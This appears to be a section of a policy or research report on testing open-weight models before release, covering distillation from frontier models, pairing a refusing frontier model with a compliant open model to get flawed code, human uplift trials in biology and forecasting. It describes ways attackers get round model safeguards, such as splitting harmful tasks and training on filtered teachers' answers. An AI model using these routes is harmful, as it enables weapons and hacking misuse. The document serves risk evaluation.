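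Kaunismaa and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the ceiling. Their 71.1% is therefore the share of the gap to Sonnet that Llama recovered. If Llama's new teacher, Claude 4 Opus, scored well above Sonnet on these tasks, Llama recovered a smaller share of the gap to Opus. A fixed gap is useful for measuring how much more dangerous the weights have become, but measuring how efficiently the attack transfers ability requires the gap to the current teacher.

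A similar problem arises when a developer compares two open-weight models. Suppose one scores 0.5 before training and the other scores 2, with the ceiling still at 3. If the first recovers 40% of its gap and the second only 10%, they reach 1.5 and 2.1, so the model with the much lower PGR is the only one over the threshold. The 24.7% result for Llama 3.1 8B does not by itself show how dangerous that model was after training.

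A release test therefore needs a reference that doesn't change with the frontier or the model under test. The obvious choice is to compare the model's score on a fixed set of tasks with a threshold the developer chose in advance. The developer can also report PGR to describe how well the training worked. Kaunismaa and colleagues note in their conclusion that the attack does not yet bring an open-weight model level with its teacher, but that it doesn't need to if the teacher is far enough above the danger threshold.

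### A stronger teacher that didn't help

OpenAI tried something similar when it tested gpt-oss for hacking. Wallace and colleagues had an internal model, a precursor of o3, attempt some of the hacking challenges set aside for training. They then fine-tuned gpt-oss on only the successful attempts. A model can learn poorly from examples written in a style unlike its own, so they also tried having gpt-oss reword each step before the fine-tuning. Neither version improved gpt-oss's results.

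The teacher was OpenAI's own model and the examples were of the skill being tested, so this was not an elicitation attack. That makes the failure more surprising, because in the chemistry study, training directly on the dangerous subject worked better than training on harmless related subjects.

One possible reason is that Llama 3.3 70B is an older chat model, while gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so a few more solved examples may have added little. Gpt-oss was probably also closer to its teacher in ability. It scored below o3, but its teacher was an earlier version of o3, and a student cannot gain much from copying a teacher only slightly better than itself.

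The tasks also differ. A student model can write a better chemistry answer by learning which details matter, whereas each action in a hacking challenge depends on what the last one revealed. The general weaknesses behind most of gpt-oss's failures, such as poor use of time, don't fully explain this result, because the teacher's successful attempts should have shown it how to avoid them. But some of those attempts were at school-level challenges, which may have needed little persistence, while the final test consisted of professional ones.

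The scoring may also have missed some progress. Anchored comparison gives partial credit, so correcting two mistakes out of ten can raise a score, but a hacking challenge gives credit only for finding the hidden text at the end. If training had helped gpt-oss get from the third step of an eight-step challenge to the seventh, its score would still have been zero.

OpenAI's experiment can't separate these explanations. Fine-tuning gpt-oss on a stronger model's chemistry answers would help, as would training an older chat model on the hacking solutions. Until someone runs these experiments, the null result is good evidence about one well-trained model and one slightly stronger teacher in 2025. A frontier model of late 2026 is a much stronger teacher than a precursor of o3, so the result is poor evidence that gpt-oss would learn nothing about hacking from it.

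OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes the unauthorised training of models on another model's outputs as a safety problem, and discusses cyber risk in particular. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, summarises an experiment on coding and defensive security in which students trained on a teacher's exact reasoning did better than students trained on summaries of it. Both groups also received a little reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning. The experiment compared two trained groups, so it doesn't show how much either gained over an untrained model. But it does indicate that the teacher's contribution in security depends on how much of its reasoning the student sees, so a developer's test has to specify that too.

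### Newer teachers and other subjects

In their conference presentation, Kaunismaa and colleagues called biology an open question because it may depend more on knowledge than chemistry does. Other work from 2026 tests parts of the method on harmless subjects, with mixed results.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) used three newer commercial models to teach mathematics to Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model. It compared training on the commercial models' worked solutions with training on questions and final answers alone. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems.

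| Training for Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

On the school problems, training on the teachers' solutions raised the student's score dramatically. The starting score is suspiciously low, though, and some of the improvement may come from learning to format answers for the scoring program. On the competition problems, training on the solutions added between one and five points compared with training on final answers alone. All three teachers can do mathematics far beyond this level, so a strong teacher was not enough to produce a large gain. The student may have been too small to learn from the harder solutions, much as Llama 3.1 8B gained less in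 chemistry than the larger Llama model.

Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, improved a model's financial reasoning by training it on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a more advanced Chinese model. A version trained on its own answers reached the same score, so the stronger teacher made no difference. In chemistry, training a model on its own answers had helped little or not at all.

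Yu and colleagues' finance models were versions of gpt-oss, which also failed to learn from a stronger teacher in OpenAI's hacking test. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the idea that a model with extensive training in reasoning gains more from practice than from imitation. If so, the chemistry results for Llama may overstate what a teacher would add to today's open-weight models, most of which have had such training. Or they may understate it, because today's teachers are much stronger than Claude 4 Opus. A developer can find out only by running the experiment on its own model, with the model's own answers as one of the baselines.

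Fine-tuning on harmless material can also make a model worse. *Fool's Gold* (2026) tested whether additional training on correct, harmless examples would repair hazardous answers that a defence had deliberately made wrong in a model with 14 billion parameters. The model's accuracy on a benchmark of biology protocols fell from 41.0% to 34.6% after a short run, and was 35.9% after a run ten times as long. The study tested a defence on a single model with one family of training methods, and it didn't examine the effect of a stronger teacher. But it is a reason to doubt that the chemistry result would automatically carry over to biology. It also means a developer whose model gets worse has to consider whether its own fine-tuning was at fault before treating the result as reassuring.

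### Using two models at the same time

An attacker can also combine the models without any training, by giving the frontier model only the harmless-looking parts of a task. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) measured the effect with three versions of Claude 3 and five open-weight models. The largest test had 300 examples in which the attacker wanted working code with a particular security flaw. GPT-4 judged whether the code would work and had the flaw.

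The researchers also had each model attempt both parts of the task by itself, to separate the benefit of combining two models from the benefit of dividing up the work. The "Alone" column gives the better of each open-weight model's two results on its own.

| Open-weight model | Alone | With Claude 3 Haiku | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
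| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 39.0% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 42.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 24.3% | 31.3% |

Alone, Claude 3 Opus scored zero because it refused, and Llama 2 70B usually complied but wrote code that didn't accomplish the task. Together they succeeded 42.7% of the time. This result is a measured example of the interaction shown in the earlier illustrative table.

Mixtral also looked far more dangerous than Llama 2 70B when each was tested alone, at 25.3% against 3.3%, but Llama 2 70B was the more dangerous model when Opus was available. A developer who compared only the individual scores would have misjudged which model posed the greater risk.

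Jones and colleagues conclude that such combinations will become more dangerous as both models improve. Their evidence is stronger for improvements in the open-weight model than for improvements in the frontier model. With Opus as the partner, the success rate ranged from 4.0% to 49.7% depending on the open-weight model. Replacing Haiku, the weakest Claude 3 model, with Opus, the strongest, changed the success rate by less than eight percentage points in every case. Each change could be due to chance, although four of the five were increases. In the chemistry study, by contrast, a better teacher nearly doubled the recovery.

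A second test used 130 examples that asked for hacking scripts. Mixtral succeeded 10.8% of the time alone and 21.5% with help from Opus. Opus alone succeeded 1.5% of the time. In both tests, one language model wrote the tasks and another judged the results without running the code, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the first test's jump from 3.3% to 42.7% is too large for modest grading errors to explain.

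Testing these combinations takes less work than testing elicitation attacks, because a developer can pair its finished model with each new frontier model without retraining anything. When OpenAI assessed gpt-oss, it took a shortcut and used the performance of a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests to estimate what an attacker could achieve by splitting a harmful request into harmless ones. The reasoning is sound if the open-weight model contributes only its compliance with harmful requests, because a frontier model that never refuses would then do at least as well as the pair. Like the rest of the study, the estimate covers only the frontier models of August 2025.

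## Trials with human participants

The experiments with teacher models and paired models scored the models' outputs. Researchers usually run a randomised trial to measure what people can do with a model's help.

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker they have in mind, most often novices, and randomly assign them to two groups so that differences in talent and motivation tend to even out. One group can use the internet but no language models, while the other can use the internet and a model. Everyone attempts the same task, and assessors who don't know who had the model judge the results against criteria chosen in advance.

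The task has to be a substitute, because nobody could responsibly let volunteers do the real one. In a laboratory trial, participants might make a harmless virus using techniques that are also needed to make a dangerous one. In a planning trial they write an attack plan that nobody will carry out, and in a computer-based trial they answer questions or write code. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term for the outcome, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

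### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, which the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone, with safety training but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Half could use the internet but not language models. The other half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the separate filters that normally block dangerous conversations.

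Together, the five tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure of success was completing the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

People with the models were 0.79 times as likely to complete the core tasks as people without them. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three-quarters.

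The results for individual steps were more favourable to the models. The difference in growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance, and people with models succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of these were completed by a larger share of the group with models than of the group without. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after few people had finished the core tasks, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered one.

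### Questions and code on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a computer-based study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, gave a very different result. It tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, including the virology and pathogen tests that Reflection AI later used on open-weight models. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who could program, typically did one longer task each, either with or without models.

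Access to models raised accuracy by 12 percentage points, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure compares the odds of success rather than accuracy. Much of the evidence comes from the ten people who answered the written questions, and they switched conditions on a fixed schedule instead of at random. Even so, the gain is too large and too consistent across the tests for these weaknesses to account for it.

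The one exception was a long virology problem for which every participant received the key scientific paper. People without models scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers suggest that handing out the paper removed the need to search for it, a task models help with. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is weaker evidence than the others.

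### Why the two results differ

Part of the explanation is that a novice can pass on a model's answer to a written question without understanding it. Models alone often outscored the novices using them, for instance by 49.2% to 25.3% on the molecular biology test. In a laboratory, the novice still has to turn the answer into a living cell culture, notice when something looks wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice. Two-fifths of Active Site's participants who had access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

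More than half of the novices without a model managed to grow cells, a task that depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists learn by doing. This counts against attributing the gap to tacit knowledge, as many people would. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, and that inexperience is therefore a poor safeguard.

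Participants had more trouble assembling DNA, which required exact sequences and the right materials. The models often got these wrong. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the correct ones. SecureBio and the research institute RAND later reviewed the transcripts. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that incorrect advice was frequent and that models from 2026 are more accurate. If wrong answers caused much of the shortfall, a better model could remove that part even if the novices were no more skilful.

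A trial's result also depends on the definition of success. Suppose, for illustration, that a model raises the chance of completing each of three independent tasks from 40% to 50%. The chance of completing all three rises only from 6.4% to 12.5%. A model can therefore help at nearly every step and still make little visible difference to the number of people who finish.

### Trials run before a release

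Before releasing Llama 3 in 2024, Meta ran one of the few trials with human participants of an unreleased open-weight model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), teams of two spent six hours writing fictitious plans for a biological or chemical attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with web search, a library of scientific papers and tools for running code. Meta found no significant uplift and judged that releasing the model carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

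The trial had the right baseline for its date and gave the model useful tools. But it tested Llama 3 as Meta built it, and no group used a stronger closed model.

Meta's hacking study had a weaker design. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes 62 employees, half of them security experts, who spent an hour on one hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different one with both a search engine and Llama 3. Because everyone had the model second, practice could have made it look more helpful than it was, or tiredness less.

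Amazon later ran a much larger planning trial on an unnamed model before its release. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They recruited 527 people with limited scientific training and divided them among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Within each scenario, one group planned with the model, another planned without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

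Amazon had decided to count uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological scenario met that test, although experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the scenario. A model can evidently give expert-level instruction without making people's plans much better than those they could write with a search engine.

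Nobody spent a second day revising plans without the model, so some of the improvement in revised plans may have come from four more hours of work. Requiring a gain in new plans as well protects against a false alarm, but a model could then help people greatly with one kind of planning and still pass.

After the radiological result, Amazon trained the model against such requests and updated its content filter. A repeat of the test no longer exceeded the limits. Neither safeguard would hold once the weights were public, so an open-weight developer would have to base its decision on the first result.

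In the most recent of these trials, Reflection AI compared two open-weight models, Beam and Kimi K3, before releasing Beam. Twenty people without a scientific education, ten per model, had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, using only their assigned model. Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the ten Kimi users. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but Kimi's average would have been about 1.1 without one user who scored 56.

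Reflection AI acknowledges that the sample was small and the difference not statistically significant, but still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had no group working without a model and so did not measure uplift. Beam's lower score may partly reflect its refusals, which an attacker could train away. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%.

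### How many people a trial needs

A trial with few successes needs a great many participants. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation of the number of people per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of p₂ − p₁ if it exists. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group.

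| Success without the model | Success with the model | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 5% | 17% | about 100 |
| 55.3% | 68.8% | about 200 |

The first row describes the illustrative novice from the earlier discussion of attackers. The third is similar to the gain in the computer-based study, which collected more data per person because many participants answered several questions. The last row is the difference between groups in growing cells in Active Site's trial, which had fewer than 80 people in each group.

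Active Site had planned for many more successes. It assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, while outside experts and forecasters expected 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

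The result still rules out the 15-point gain that the forecasters expected, since the interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7. But a developer that had set its limit at 5 points could not use the trial to show that the models were below it. The upper end of the interval is the figure to compare with a threshold, and a finding of "no significant uplift" does not include that figure.

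With ten people in each group, a trial can detect only very large effects. If nobody in the internet group succeeds, at least five of the ten people with the model must succeed for the usual two-sided test to give a significant result. A model that enabled three in ten novices to do something they otherwise could not would usually pass such a trial.

Researchers can learn more from each participant by scoring partial progress, as Active Site did with its 22 steps and Amazon did with its ratings of plans. Trials scored this way need fewer people because they distinguish someone who nearly finished from someone who never started. However, a better plan or an extra completed step is not a successful attack, so the developer has to argue separately for how much it matters.

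### A trial with four groups

None of these trials gave people an open-weight model fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible. A trial meant to inform a decision to publish weights would need to include one, alongside a frontier service that attackers could use even if the weights were not published. The success rates below are illustrative.

| Group | Tools in addition to the internet | Success rate |
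|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 5% |
| 2 | Safeguarded frontier model | 8% |
| 3 | Safeguarded frontier model and the open-weight model as shipped | 10% |
| 4 | Safeguarded frontier model and the open-weight model after worst-case fine-tuning | 18% |

The last two groups keep the frontier service because the earlier experiments showed that two models together can do more than either alone. In this example, the shipped model adds 2 points to what attackers could already do, and the fine-tuned version adds 10. The 18% is the figure to compare with a ceiling on absolute risk. The first group shows how much of the total comes from AI, including the frontier service, and that share may be large. In the computer-based study, 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

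Worst-case fine-tuning here should include training on a frontier model's harmless answers as well as the developer's hazardous material. Otherwise, the fourth group would test a weaker attack than the one that motivated the trial.

Detecting the 2-point gain from the shipped model would take about 3,200 people per group, compared with about 175 for the 10-point gain from the fine-tuned one. A developer that can't run all four groups should therefore keep the second and fourth, because that comparison matters most for release and probably shows the largest difference. Existing practice is nearly the opposite, since both Meta and Reflection AI tested models without describing any fine-tuning for harm.

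Nobody runs the full design, and cost is only part of the reason. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), whose account comes from one of the people who ran it. METR's figures for two leading biology benchmarks are $0.4 million and $2.9 million. The trial also took four people more than a year, and METR considers the need for skilled staff a greater obstacle than cost. The fourth group adds another problem, because the developer would be giving hundreds of strangers a model it had deliberately made dangerous. It would have to keep that model on its own machines, monitor every conversation and block requests unrelated to the harmless task.

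Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Even Moonshot's twelve-day trial period for Kimi K3.1 Pro was less than a quarter as long as Active Site's, which lasted eight weeks.

Results also become outdated before they are published. METR counted four frontier model launches during Active Site's eight-week trial, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* tested 157 lower-skilled participants over about five months in a trial of AI help with hacking. In the computer-based study, models working alone averaged 41.1% on the pathogen test. On a 2026 version of that test, all thirteen open-weight models that Reflection AI compared scored at least 48.3%. The versions may differ in difficulty, but novices can now download models that probably contain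 more relevant knowledge than the closed models in that study.

### Calibrating benchmarks with occasional trials

METR's answer to the timing problem is to run a large trial about every six months and use it to check the benchmarks that companies run on each new model. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing several models together is cheaper than running a trial for each.

To calibrate a benchmark this way, researchers would need models with a range of scores. Suppose, again for illustration, that models scoring 30, 50 and 70 on a benchmark give novices 2, 5 and 8 points of uplift in the laboratory. A new model that scores 60 would then probably give about 6.5 points, and its developer could make that estimate in an afternoon. The trials don't yet show how uplift changes with benchmark score, because Active Site let participants use many models freely and compared them as a single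 group.

The two 2025 studies also show that the choice of human task matters as much as the choice of benchmark. High benchmark scores would seem to bring large uplift if calibrated against written questions, but little or none if calibrated against laboratory tasks. Laboratory tasks are closer to what an attacker has to do, but the laboratory estimate is so imprecise that a benchmark calibrated with it would have an interval running from negative uplift to substantial uplift.

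Fine-tuning could also change the relationship between a model's benchmark score and how much it helps a novice. A developer might raise the score by training the model on similar questions without making it any more useful to a novice. Training it to explain procedures more clearly could help a novice a great deal but leave a multiple-choice score unchanged. A relationship measured on models as shipped may therefore not hold for the modified versions that an open-weight developer has to worry about, so each calibration trial would have to include some fine-tuned models.

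Even a precise estimate of uplift would not be an estimate of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is an opinion about a hypothetical result, but it illustrates how many other obstacles they thought an attacker would face.

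METR limits its proposal to releases that a company can meaningfully reverse, where a few months of higher risk between trials may be tolerable. That excludes open-weight releases, but calibrated benchmarks could still help an open-weight developer decide when to wait. If its fine-tuned model scores higher than any model in the previous trial, the calibration doesn't cover it, and the developer has good reason to hold back the weights until a new trial covers it.

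## Projecting a test result forward as frontier models improve

A developer about to publish a model's weights has to estimate both what the model can do today and what it could do with next year's teacher models. Kaunismaa and colleagues don't give a method for this, but their chemistry results are detailed enough to try one and see where it fails.

### Six steps to a forecast

A forecast could proceed as follows:

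1. Choose a fixed set of dangerous tasks, a way of scoring them and a threshold.
2. Fine-tune separate copies of the open-weight model on answers from successively stronger teachers, keeping the subject, number and length of the answers the same.
3. Plot each copy's score on the dangerous tasks against its teacher's general capability.
4. Estimate how capable the best available teacher will be on a chosen future date, and extend the plot to that point.
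5. Add a margin for error.
6. Compare the total with the threshold.

Let c(T) be the capability of the best teacher expected by date T, and S(c) the open-weight model's score after training on a teacher of capability c. With a margin m and a threshold θ, the model passes if

S(c(T)) + m < θ

The developer can fit a line to results from two teacher models, but needs at least one more to check whether the trend is linear. The developer also needs several training runs per teacher to measure how much results vary between runs.

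The plot uses capability instead of release dates because good teacher models are released at irregular intervals. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) similarly forecast in two steps. It predicted a model's general score, taken from a site where people vote for the better of two answers, from its release date, and then predicted benchmark results from that score. With the steps separated, a developer can revise c(T) when a strong model comes out early without repeating its fine-tuning runs.

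The developer should also write down T before training anything, as Zhang recommends for the attacker's profile. Otherwise, a developer whose projection shows the model crossing the threshold in ten months could choose to look only nine months ahead.

### The line through Llama's results

Kaunismaa and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the ceiling throughout, so their percentages can be compared directly. Llama 3.3 70B reached 38.8% when trained on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 71.1% when trained on answers from Claude 4 Opus, released eleven months later.

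That is a rise of 32.3 points, or about 2.9 a month. At the same rate, Llama would need roughly ten more months to gain the remaining 28.9 points, passing 100% in March 2026. It would reach 125% by December 2026. The 100% threshold is used here only for illustration. It marks the ability of one model from 2024, and nobody has established that this level is dangerous.

A third result in the study can be used to test the method. In a separate experiment on safeguards, the researchers trained Llama on answers from Claude 3.6 Sonnet, the October 2024 successor to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Llama recovered 47.2% of the gap. A developer who drew a line through the results for these two Sonnet models would have predicted about 62% for May 2025, nine points below the actual figure.

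Noise alone could explain a miss of that size. Kaunismaa and colleagues give standard errors of 3.4 to 4.9 points in their comparison of training subjects. If each main result has a standard error of four points, the 95% range for when the line through the 2024 and 2025 teachers passes 100% runs from November 2025 to November 2026. A cautious developer in May 2025 would have used the earlier date and expected its model to stay under the illustrative threshold for about five and a half months, rather than the ten months projected from the line alone.

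The direction of the trend is more certain than its timing. Each new release in both the Anthropic and OpenAI families produced a better student than the one before, but no public result appears to extend this series to a teacher from 2026. The mathematics study described earlier did use 2026 teachers, but they taught a different subject to a much smaller model.

### Why the line may bend

A straight line assumes that each improvement in the teacher will help the student as much as the last one did. The table compares that line with a curve that levels off at 90%, an invented limit. The line and the curve both pass through the first and third measurements.

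| Teacher | Measured | Straight line | Curve levelling off at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 38.8% | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet, October 2024 | 47.2% | 51% | 55% |
| Claude 4 Opus, May 2025 | 71.1% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Best teacher in December 2026 | Not measured | 125% | 86% |

The middle measurement is closer to the line but not far enough from the curve to rule it out. The two forecasts for December 2026 differ by almost 40 points, and only one is above the illustrative threshold.

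Llama may have limits that no teacher can overcome. A model with 70 billion parameters can store only a limited amount of chemistry knowledge, and on some tasks Llama's score stopped improving after 500 training examples. However, Llama reached about 180% on one task, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level is not a general limit.

Scores can also level off because the grader misses mistakes that a better teacher corrects. A developer who sees a plateau should therefore ask experts to compare answers from the last few versions before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

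Stricter safeguards on the teacher may not flatten the curve. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested a demonstration system whose filters had withstood thousands of hours of attempts to get past them. It refused 99.92% of their usual harmless chemistry questions, but it answered enough other harmless questions for them to train Llama to 49.0%, slightly more than the 47.2% Llama reached with answers from the unfiltered Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Anyone forecasting that better filters will slow the rise would need separate evidence for it.

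This evidence comes mainly from one open-weight model and one kind of chemistry. When OpenAI tried to teach gpt-oss hacking with a somewhat stronger model, gpt-oss didn't improve, so its line would have been flat. A newer model in another subject might have a steeper line than Llama's. The slope of 2.9 points a month is an example of the calculation, and other developers can't use it for their own models.

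### Putting teachers on one scale

To plot results against capability, a developer needs a single scale for models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) provides one by combining many benchmarks. It follows a method from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, that method comes from item response theory, the statistics used in many school examinations.

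The idea is to estimate the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. A simple version of the relationship is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Because models and benchmarks share one scale, Epoch AI can place a model that has taken only some of the tests, and can compare an old model with a new one even if the old tests have become too easy.

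On the ECI scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4, the better of the two teachers in the chemistry study, at 143.4. Llama's score rose by 32.3 percentage points as its teacher's capability rose by 13.4 ECI points, or about 2.4 percentage points per ECI point. If that rate held, Llama would match Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a teacher at about 155. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex reached that level on 5 February 2026, a month before the date projected from the calendar line.

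The two methods diverge after that. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. With Fable 5.2 as the teacher, the capability line gives about 145%, while the calendar line gives about 123% for the same month. Teachers improved faster after May 2025 than before, which the calendar line cannot reflect.

The projection from the capability line depends heavily on Claude Opus 4's score, which Epoch AI puts between 140.4 and 150.4. If the true score is at the bottom of that range, Llama would match Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a teacher that scores about 150. If it is at the top, the teacher would need to score about 169. The index also measures general ability rather than how well a model's answers teach organic chemistry, so a new model that gains most of its points from programming might be no better as a chemistry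 teacher. The developer can check this by giving each teacher a short test of harmless questions from the relevant subject and plotting the students' results against that score as well.

### Forecasting the next teacher

Even with a perfect plot, projecting a result forward requires a forecast of c(T), and the pace of progress has changed at least once since 2024. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before. It dates the change to April 2024, around the time developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning.

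AI progress may have accelerated a second time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Its central estimate, as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

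A developer that ignored this possibility would have made a large error. Between the releases of the two chemistry teachers, Anthropic's models gained about 1.2 ECI points a month. At that pace, the company's best model in November 2026 would have scored about 165, more than nine points below Fable 5.2. On the chemistry line, the student's predicted score would then be off by about 23 percentage points.

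Projecting a year ahead is harder still. If the old pace was 1.2 points a month, METR's interval gives a gain of 19 to 43 points over the next twelve months. Even if the developer runs the chemistry test flawlessly, it will have little idea where on the plot to read the answer.

Limits on computing power don't narrow the range much. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes a large part of the recent improvement to better algorithms, which can produce a stronger model with the same computing power or less. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A forecast based on how many chips a company can buy would miss this kind of progress.

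Companies' measurements may give some early warning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text at the end of its first stage of training. He notes that this loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after that stage. But it doesn't reflect later reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems, so a model could become much better at teaching chemistry without any change in its pretraining loss.

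### Stand-ins for teachers that don't exist yet

A developer can avoid some of this forecasting by testing with something more powerful than attackers can use today.

The most direct choice of teacher is an unreleased frontier model. Anthropic's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November. If OpenAI planned another open-weight release, it could use that model as the teacher and measure a result it would otherwise have to guess.

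Such a test covers the period until the public can use an equally good teacher, which may be only a few months. It doesn't cover later models, or a rival's model that is better at chemistry. A company whose open-weight release is its best model also can't run the test alone. It would need a frontier developer to generate the training answers or run the whole test, and the two are usually competitors.

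A second option is to remove the safeguards from a current frontier model and test it directly. A student model trained only by copying a teacher is unlikely to do much better than the teacher overall. If the frontier model is well below the danger threshold, the developer can reasonably conclude that today's teachers won't take the open-weight model above it. Developers are losing this option as frontier models improve. Zhang notes that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it could not confidently rule out that the model might help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Like OpenAI's comparison with o3, the test also doesn't cover better models released later.

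The developer can also train its model on harmful material instead of harmless answers, which would cover an attacker who got past the teacher's safeguards or had a private collection of documents. In the chemistry study, this raised recovery from 33.7% to 50.9% with the same teacher. As an allowance for future teachers, that increase covers only about five months of progress. On the path through Llama's three results, better teachers raised recovery above 50.9% in that time with harmless answers alone.

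Company safety policies allow for progress in another way, by setting intervals between tests. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing, and at least every three months. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. These figures indicate how long the companies were willing to trust a result. A developer that publishes weights can't act on a later retest, so a single margin would have to cover all the later intervals.

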